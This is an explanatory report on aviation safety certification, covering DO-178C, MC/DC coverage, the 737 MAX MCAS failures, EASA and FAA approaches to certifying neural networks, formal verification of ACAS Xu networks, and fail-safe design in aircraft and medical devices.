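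Manufacturers therefore use common-cause analysis to gather engineering evidence that failures are independent. In a zonal analysis, they check each compartment of the aircraft for faults, such as a leak or a chafed cable, that could affect neighbouring equipment. They also trace the effects of outside events such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning, and look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could defeat both channels. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent, so the overheating bay would break the rule even if it overheated only once in a trillion hours. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, and a fault tree built this way does not cover an attacker who disables both channels.

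Failures that nobody notices need separate treatment. If channel B is a standby that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken can reach 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 1%. Multiplying this by channel A's failure rate gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, again 100 times over the limit. Checking every ten hours would reduce this to 10⁻⁹. The 2024 rule adds limits for such pairs of failures. For any one active failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it to cause a catastrophe may total at most 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure exists, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The manufacturer must also show that adding more protection is impractical.

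The hazard class also sets the development assurance level, which engineers then allocate to the parts of the design. They usually follow ARP4754B, a guideline from the standards body SAE International. It generally assigns level A to a function whose failure could be catastrophic. If two independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause that failure, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. Like the fault tree, this allocation depends on independence, but here the engineers need confidence that two teams have not made the same mistake. In June 2026, the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) added advice on applying the guideline and stated that its contents are recommendations, not regulatory requirements.

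### What DO-178C asks for instead of a failure rate

The FAA distinguishes failures, in which a part stops working as intended, from errors, which are mistakes such as a wrong requirement or a faulty line of code. An error may cause a failure. A worn pump fails at some rate even if its design is perfect, whereas a program fails only when it receives an input that exposes a mistake. Developers who knew of that input would normally correct the mistake.

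Engineers can test a simple system completely. For a complex one, the FAA accepts that complete testing may be impossible because nobody can identify all the states, or impractical because there are too many tests. Manufacturers may then rely on development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that errors have been found and corrected. DO-178C, published by the US standards organisation RTCA in 2011, sets out this work for software. It warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so analysts cannot use levels in a safety assessment as they use hardware failure rates.

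Developers following DO-178C write high-level requirements from the system design, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that a reviewer can trace the links in either direction and spot untested requirements or code that no requirement calls for. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Testers write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and run them on the executable program. At the higher levels, more of the checks must be done by someone other than the person who did the work. Rushby counted 66 objectives at level A in the previous edition, DO-178B, 65 at level B, 57 at C and 28 at D.

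Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program raises the spoilers, panels on the wing that help an aircraft stay on the ground after landing, according to this decision:

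deploy = armed AND (wheels spinning OR weight on wheels)

| Test | Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "armed" and have different outcomes, so they show that "armed" affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for "wheels spinning", and tests 3 and 4 for "weight on wheels". Four tests are enough, while testing every combination would take eight. For a decision with ten conditions, the minimum is usually 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

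If a programmer forgot the weight sensor and wrote "armed AND wheels spinning", test 4 would fail. Tests 1 and 2 alone would make the decision come out both true and false, which satisfies the level B criterion, but they would miss the mistake. Rushby explained that MC/DC is also useful beyond thorough testing. The tests come from the requirements but coverage is measured on the code, so the requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code, and any code that no requirement calls for shows up as unexercised.

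The method is much weaker against a missing requirement. If the spoilers should also stay down unless the engines are at idle, but nobody wrote that down, all four tests pass and coverage is complete. (It also has little to measure in a learned model, whose behaviour comes mostly from arithmetic on parameters.)

### Does careful development justify a number?

Hazardous conditions are allowed to occur 100 times as often as catastrophic ones. By Rushby's count, the software standard DO-178B sets 65 objectives for the hazardous case. For the catastrophic case, it adds one more objective and requires more independent checking. No one has shown that these additions make software fail 100 times less often. Rushby called this a conundrum, because the limits are on failure rates, the objectives are about correctness, and DO-178B contains no explicit argument connecting them. A program might contain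 a serious mistake even if its team completed every objective, or contain none even if its team was less disciplined.

Aviation authorities have avoided claiming more. EASA once proposed guidance that treated the level of confidence from development assurance as a "safety objective", like the probability limits. Sixteen stakeholders, including Airbus and Boeing, commented on the package. Some found the idea controversial, and EASA withdrew the text. DO-178C does allow other evidence. The section headings in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) list software reliability models and service history under "alternative methods". A manufacturer that wants to use a reliability model has to justify it, which is hard for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

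The main evidence is operating experience. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, although there had been lesser accidents and incidents. Software had also prevented many crashes. Ground-proximity warning systems had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

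This record is considerable evidence of safety. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year for 20 years without a crash caused by software, the 3/n bound would put the rate of such crashes below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the software on an average aircraft combined. But the bound describes an average over many programs, most of them mature, and would not hold for a new program on its first flight. The record also depends on the backups and pilots that kept software errors from causing crashes. Rushby listed other possible explanations, including the industry's habit of learning from accidents, the slow pace of change between generations of aircraft, and experienced companies with a safety culture. He concluded that the approach seemed to work, but that factors outside the standard might be partly responsible. If so, a newcomer who completes the same objectives may not get the same results.

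Rushby described one way to connect correctness with failure rates, based on earlier work by Bertolini, Littlewood and Strigini. A program is "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is, and a higher development assurance level is a reason to raise that probability. The rest is multiplication:

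expected failure rate = probability that the program is imperfect × failure rate if it is imperfect

If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect program would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the expected failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing can support the 10⁻⁶ figure, since a thousand units can accumulate three million failure-free hours in about four months. The 1 in 1,000 figure is much harder to justify. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method's track record, (n + 1)/(n + 2), an assessor with no other information would need about 1,000 earlier programs, all free of safety failures, to reduce the doubt to 1 in 1,000. Those programs would also have to be similar enough to the next one to count as evidence for it. This approach shows where development evidence enters the calculation, but the probability of imperfection is still largely an expert's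 opinion.

### Can a second program make up for the doubt?

To guard against a mistake in one program, a manufacturer could have separate teams each write a version and use the output that most versions agree on. This may help less than it seems to because, as the previous section explained, separately written programs can fail together.

The experiment that Butler and Finelli cited is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those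 of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced fewer than 130 such inputs. On two of the 1,255, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult cases.

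The published counts imply that a majority vote among three programs chosen at random would still have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. A manufacturer who multiplied the failure rates together would therefore have overstated the improvement by a factor of more than 30.

Critics objected that the programmers were students and that 200 acceptance tests were too few, so the programs contained mistakes that an aircraft supplier would have caught. This is a good reason not to apply the factor of 19 to aircraft, but it does little to show that separately written programs fail independently, because better testing removes the easy mistakes and may leave the ones that several teams share. Using separate teams also cannot protect against an error in the specification they all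 receive.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. In that position, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

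*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that Boeing had classified an uncommanded activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had considered a single sensor appropriate because of its assumptions about pilots, and that the design had met the certification requirements.

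Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted stabiliser movement at once, pull back on the control column, correct the trim, and cut power to the stabiliser motors if the movement continued. It had tested this in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only the stabiliser movement, without the sensor fault that would cause it. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. Each time they corrected the trim, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later, and it did so more than 20 times.

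The evening before the crash, a different Lion Air crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the motors and landed safely. A safety assessment, though, needs to establish how often crews would manage this. Boeing's assessment assumed a response within about four seconds, but the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation and found the result catastrophic.

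A rough calculation shows how much depended on the pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in a million flight hours. If every crew recovers, the catastrophe rate is zero, but if one crew in ten does not, it is 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit. The single-failure rule would forbid the design without this arithmetic, but only if somebody had first classified the condition as catastrophic.

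The assessment also did not fully reflect later changes to the design. Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to about 0.6° of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° so that MCAS would work at low speed, but the classification stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the certification documents sent to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a correction, according to a risk assessment that the House committee later released.

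MCAS pushed the nose down when its input showed a high angle, as Boeing had specified, and the investigators did not trace the crashes to code that departed from its requirements. Tracing that requirement to the code, or achieving full MC/DC, would have confirmed that the program was correct. Rushby had written in 2011 that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, and in his terms MCAS was correct but not perfect. Defenders of DO-178C can fairly argue that the standard worked and that Boeing made the mistake before the software work began. But this also weakens the service record as evidence of safety, because a record that excludes requirements errors leaves out the errors that matter most, and one that includes them now contains two crashes of a type that had been in service for less than two years.

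Before allowing the MAX to fly again in the US in November 2020, the FAA required new software that compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event. The following month, Congress passed a certification reform law with an instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements that instruction. Manufacturers should now also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all.

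The FAA still does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to pilot error. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a warning and that the required actions will not overload them, the analysis may assume that the pilots will complete those actions successfully. The fault tree can then include a failure rate for every sensor and motor but none for those actions.

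## Can a machine-learned function be certified for an aircraft?

Aviation authorities will consider a learned model for functions whose failure would do limited harm, but they have not agreed on a method for functions at development assurance levels A and B. The FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. EASA is writing general rules first, but neither those rules nor the industry standard meant to support them is finished.

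### Where the argument for conventional software breaks

DO-178C relies on detailed requirements, traceable code and structural coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why this approach does not work for a neural network, a learned model built from layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons.

Engineers can write a high-level requirement for the runway classifier, such as detecting any vehicle at 1,500 metres in daylight. They cannot write the more detailed requirement below it, because nobody can define "vehicle" as a rule about pixels, so a collection of labelled pictures has to serve as that requirement. If the collection contains no snowploughs, the requirement in effect leaves them out, and a reviewer who reads only the written documents will not notice.

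Tracing the software to its requirements fails too. One of the classifier's parameters might have the value −0.038, which contributes a little to every answer, and no engineer can name the requirement it serves. In conventional software, code that serves no requirement is a warning sign because it may do something unintended, and by that standard every parameter in a network would be a warning sign.

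Structural coverage becomes too easy to achieve. A program that runs a network repeatedly multiplies inputs by parameters, adds the results, and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. Every picture goes through all of these steps, so a single test, even with a photograph of empty sky, can give 100% coverage. In the spoiler program of the previous section, different inputs took different paths, so finding a path that no test had taken could reveal a mistake.

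Conventional methods still apply to the software that runs the network. They can catch a memory error or a parameter loaded into the wrong place, and so show that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but they give little evidence that the network itself is right.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, the planned actions to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the model performs as required, generalises to new inputs and is robust. EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sets out objectives for this and serves as early guidance until formal rules exist. The paper drew partly on EASA's joint studies with the Swiss company Daedalean that used a visual landing system as their test case, according to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural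 Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024).

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The runway warning shows what happens at each stage.

Work begins with the usual safety assessment, which sets the assurance level. Engineers then define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the runway warning, it might cover paved runways in daylight, with visibility above three kilometres and the sun at least 10° above the horizon. Excluding low sun makes the demonstration easier, but it leaves pilots without a warning when they may miss a vehicle themselves.

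The domain determines what data the engineers need. Four kinds of weather, three runway surfaces, five types of vehicle and five ranges of distance make 300 combinations. A set of 10,000 pictures averages only 33 per combination, and even if the function got all 33 right, its error rate for that combination could still be as high as about 9%. Engineers have to state how complete the data and how accurate the labels must be, then check the data against those requirements. They also keep the training, validation and test data separate and record where every picture came from.

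During training, developers document the process well enough for an auditor to trace any version of the model back to its data and settings. If they want to use the training process as evidence, they must qualify the training software. EASA prefers evidence that comes mainly from the frozen model. Developers test this model on independent data that reflect operational conditions, and check how it responds to small changes in its input and to abnormal conditions.

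The other half of the W converts the trained model into a form an aircraft computer can run, which can change the model's answers. Suppose the classifier warns the pilot when its score is above 0.5, and a distant truck scores 0.503. If the aircraft's computer stores scores in steps of 1/128 to save memory, it rounds the score to 0.5 and gives no warning. Developers therefore have to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can check this only after integrating the model into the wider system or software, because separate tests of the hardware and software items would not reveal the difference.

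EASA also asks for explanations suited to the reader. An engineer may need to know which pixels led to a warning, while a pilot needs something short enough to use during a landing. When nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects other safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

The process makes omissions easier to find, since a reviewer can count the pictures of wet runways and ask why there are so few. But this works only if somebody has listed wet runways as a condition. DO-178C has the same weakness with missing requirements, but it is more serious here because so much of the intended behaviour is in the data.

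EASA's limits on use reflect these doubts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and it will not accept any in items at level A or B. Developers also cannot claim a lower level for a model merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how far a model's error rate on new inputs may be from the rate its developers measured. The simplest one uses held-out samples, such as the test set. If there are n independent samples from the conditions of use, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

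P(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for ε gives:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), so for n = 10,000, ε = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

The true error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. A classifier that gets 1% of the test pictures wrong could get 2.4% wrong in service. That may be adequate for a performance floor, but it is far above the failure rates that aviation allows. Making the margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples, so a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ samples.

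Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. In the same example, a calculation designed for right-or-wrong answers would put the upper limit at about 1.2%, and a test with no errors would give the 3/n bound, or 0.03%. Better statistics therefore narrow the gap considerably but do not close it.

The gap is a problem even at level C, where the corresponding failure condition may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. If any wrong decision could cause that condition, a classifier that makes one decision a second would have to classify about a billion independent test pictures without an error. The rest of the system therefore has to provide most of the protection, for example by leaving the decision to a pilot who can also see the runway.

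Separate bounds for each condition are looser still. If the engineers divide the 10,000 pictures equally among 20 conditions and want all 20 bounds to hold at once, the margin for each condition grows to about 8 percentage points.

Learning theory also offers bounds that use only the training data, but they have to allow for the training process having chosen the model to fit those data. A basic version treats the process as a choice among N possible models:

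ε = √((ln N + ln 40) / 2n)

A network with 13,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 288,000. With 100,000 training samples, ε is 1.2, or 120 percentage points. This bound is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Matching the 1.4 points from the held-out test would take nearly 800 million training samples, and the many image classifiers with millions of parameters would need far more. Researchers have developed sharper bounds, but the held-out test has the advantage of a bound that does not depend on the size of the model.

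EASA published this objective before there was an accepted way to meet it. MLEAP, an EU-funded research project, looked for practical ways to demonstrate generalisation bounds and assessed whether existing verification tools were practical to use. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would use the project's results to help complete its anticipated means of compliance. In a later account, Bezzecchi and colleagues still describe formal methods and automatically generated test data as options under exploration. They expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, so MLEAP does not seem to have led to a standard calculation that an applicant can submit.

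### The unfinished rules

| Document | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA has yet to publish responses |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
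| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Frozen models trained on labelled data, up to level C | Draft |

EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act. It proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. Aircraft manufacturers therefore still have no final rule written for their products.

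EASA (2026) described Proposed Issue 03, released in June, as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The paper extends EASA's guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge. The guidance is exploratory, and its wider scope does not mean EASA is ready to approve such systems.

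ED-324/ARP6983 is a draft standard that could serve learned models as DO-178C serves software. A joint group from the European standards body EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE International has worked on it since 2019. The draft uses the W-shaped process and introduces the "machine learning constituent", which groups one or more models with the data processing they need so that engineers can assess them as a unit. The existing software and hardware standards still apply below the level of the constituent.

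The first release of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) stops at level C. The group behind it has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and a manufacturer cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for either. The standard also excludes models that keep learning in service, information security and human factors.

The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of error. This departs from DO-178C, whose levels do not imply a failure rate. A classifier that misses 3% of vehicles can satisfy a requirement to detect 97%, and the safety assessment must then show that the aircraft is safe despite the misses. Analysts can use the measured error rate, but the misses may all happen in low sun, when the pilot is also most likely to overlook a truck.

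The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the group was then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

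EASA can set special conditions for an individual project, so manufacturers do not have to wait. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. As of autumn 2026, EASA does not appear to have announced that approval.

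Research projects have gone somewhat further than approvals. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work showing that learned models can fit existing development processes up to level C in selected uses, such as classifying runway signs. Such work shows that a team can produce the required kinds of evidence, but no authority has to accept that evidence.

### The FAA's route and the Collins cruise-level adviser

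The FAA started with individual applications and plans to develop broader standards from what it learns. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, then published a roadmap in 2024. Applicants use existing processes where they are adequate. Otherwise, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for that project and record it in an "issue paper". The FAA wants to begin with low-risk functions and with models that do not change in service.

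Collins Aerospace, a US avionics manufacturer, used this route for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm could do this but needed a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function was classified at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot always makes the decision. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial so that they could work out what evidence to require with little risk to flights.

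Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network, its intended use and its operational design domain. The paper also covered how the company had collected and prepared the training data, the tools and settings it had used in training, and test results showing that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. Being only one component of a larger piece of software did not entitle the network to any relief from the usual assurance requirements.

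The case shows that existing rules can accommodate a neural network, although an issue paper settles only how to demonstrate compliance and does not by itself approve a product. The published account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer works for Collins. The case is also close to the easiest possible. The original algorithm can supply correct answers to compare with the network's, whereas the runway classifier needs people to label every picture. A poor altitude suggestion would normally waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. Little of this would carry over to a camera system at level C, let alone a flight control at level A.

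The FAA's experience with applicants has shaped its main objection to ED-324, which is that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
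- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good an output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all the valid input values.

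For the cruise-level adviser, a sensitivity requirement might be that a one-kilogram change in the aircraft's weight must not move the suggested altitude by thousands of feet. An engineer can check this on the finished network, however it was trained.

There is a good case for the FAA's emphasis. Authorities trust DO-178C largely because software developed under it has served well for decades. Learning assurance has no such record, so completing its objectives is weaker evidence that the resulting model is safe. But testing the finished model cannot show rare failures either, as the generalisation bounds show, and evidence about how engineers chose the data may reveal a gap that the test set shares. The two approaches also overlap, since EASA requires performance tests on the frozen model and the FAA's last characteristic is about data.

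Disagreement between regulators is still expensive, because a manufacturer might have to demonstrate the same model twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, and the US industry association AIA has asked regulators to recognise one another's safety findings. EASA's main worry about ED-324 has been that it would arrive too late to support the agency's own rules, and the continuing delay suggests that the worry was justified.

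### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification can sometimes avoid the limits of testing. A program tries to prove mathematically that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range, not just for sampled inputs.

The standard example is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system was designed around a table of about two gigabytes that scores each possible manoeuvre. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the lowest-scoring of these five options becomes the advice.

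Even with five inputs, testing every combination of 100 values per input would take 10 billion tests and leave the points in between unchecked. But engineers can specify what the network must do for given inputs. For example, if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. If it is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn.

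Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

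Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose the verifier must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a rough bound puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is zero and y is at most 1. If x is zero or less, a is zero and y is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5. A modern verifier repeats this on a large scale, splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

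The 2017 paper "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" describes a verifier and uses it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier proved many of them, including the one about an aircraft directly ahead, on the networks it checked. It also found a violation that random tests might have missed. When the two aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to continue that advice or declare the conflict over, but for at least one input it did neither.

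Reluplex took between seconds and days for each check, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the leading tools solved most of the listed ACAS Xu problems in seconds or tens of seconds. Better algorithms account for part of this speedup, and many current tools also run on graphics processors.

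The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, some on much larger networks. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, appeared in 18 problems with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The 186 ACAS Xu problems had an average limit of about two minutes. Tools can now attempt networks thousands of times larger than those in ACAS Xu, but the properties they check on image classifiers are usually much narrower.

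A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and some of its problems are designed to catch unsound tools. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the verifier that came second in 2026, over two months. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted credit for such a tool's proofs would have to justify trusting it. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could therefore fail on the aircraft's processor.

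A sound proof covers only the properties that engineers chose to check. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, so they do not show that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow a series of instructions. Cofer (2023) reported a similar check on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction. Engineers also checked the case of an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, and found that the network did not turn away.

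Perception is harder because nobody can write the property down. "An aircraft directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles, but "a truck on the runway" is not a range of pixel values. Engineers usually settle for local robustness, which means that the classifier's answer stays the same for every picture within a small distance ε of a chosen one:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, f(x′) = f(x)

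This proof matters for resistance to attack, but it covers only tiny changes to pictures that engineers already have. If the truck is a metre further left, thousands of pixels may change by more than ε, and the proof no longer applies.

One benchmark in the competition is designed to avoid this problem by placing a second network in front of the one that examines the picture. The second network takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and generates a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. Engineers can then state a property in terms of five inputs, as they did for ACAS Xu, and check whether the examining network recovers the right distance. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the stated range, but it does not cover a snowplough or a wet runway at dawn if the generator never learned to draw them.

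## What counts as failing safely in an aircraft, a clinic and a market?

Stopping is the simplest response to a failure, but it is safe only if nobody needs the system in the next few minutes. In flight, an aircraft's critical functions must keep working after a failure or pass to a pilot who can take over. A medical device can often stop and sound an alarm, though some patients need their treatment to continue. A stock exchange can halt trading without physically harming anyone, but people who need to sell must wait, and the price may fall further before they can.

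### Aircraft: hand over safely or keep working

An automatic landing system for poor visibility can be designed to fail safely in either of two ways. A fail-passive system may disconnect after a failure if it leaves the aircraft steady and on course for the pilot to take over. A fail-operational system completes the landing despite the failure.

Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the specifications that accompany it, a fail-passive system may lose automatic control below the decision height at most once in 1,000 approaches. The decision height is the height at which the pilot must commit to landing or climb away. The system must also detect and neutralise any reasonably foreseeable failure before it significantly disturbs the flight path. After a disconnection, the pilot must be able to abandon the landing from any point down to touchdown without exceptional skill, alertness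 or strength.

An airline that flew 50,000 such approaches a year could have 50 disconnections close to the ground, and its pilots would have to manage all of them. EASA suggests that manufacturers typically demonstrate the manoeuvre with ten test flights, supported by simulation where necessary. Ten successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about one in four, with 95% confidence. The case therefore depends heavily on simulation and on existing knowledge of how pilots fly this manoeuvre.

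In thicker fog the pilot may not see enough of the runway to take over, so the system has to keep working. Total loss of a fail-operational system close to the ground must be "extremely remote", which EASA's general rules for large aeroplanes tie to a limit of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. After one failure, the system must still meet the fail-passive requirements. Designers must also ensure that its redundant parts cannot all disconnect at once, since a fault that triggers every channel's self-protection would leave the aircraft with no working channel.

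### Medical devices: one fault at a time

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires devices to be "single-fault safe". A device is in a single-fault condition when one protective measure is defective or one abnormal condition is present, according to the standard's definitions as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers. The risk must remain acceptable in that condition throughout the device's expected service life.

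Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011), a summary by a testing company, describes two main ways to meet this requirement. A manufacturer can rely on one protective measure if the probability that it fails is negligible. Otherwise, the device needs a second measure, and the manufacturer must show either that the first fault will be detected before the second measure fails, or that the second measure is very unlikely to fail during the device's life. Testers apply only one fault at a time. The manufacturer sets its own policy on acceptable risk, whereas aviation authorities publish numerical limits.

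As with an aircraft's standby channel, the danger from a hidden fault depends on how often the part is tested. Suppose a heated cot for newborn babies has a temperature controller and a separate switch that cuts the power if the cot gets too hot. Each fails on average once in 100 years, and the cot stays in service for ten. If nobody ever tests the switch, about one cot in 200 will overheat with nothing to stop it. With an automatic daily test, the figure drops to about one in 700,000.

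The Johner Institute, a consultancy, advises designers to assume that if a fault stays hidden, a second will eventually occur, and to treat a failure as part of normal operation if they cannot detect it or estimate its probability. The standard does not require this. The clinic's retina classifier is a learned model whose errors nobody can detect at the time, so designers who followed the advice would have to show that the device remains safe after a wrong answer and one further fault.

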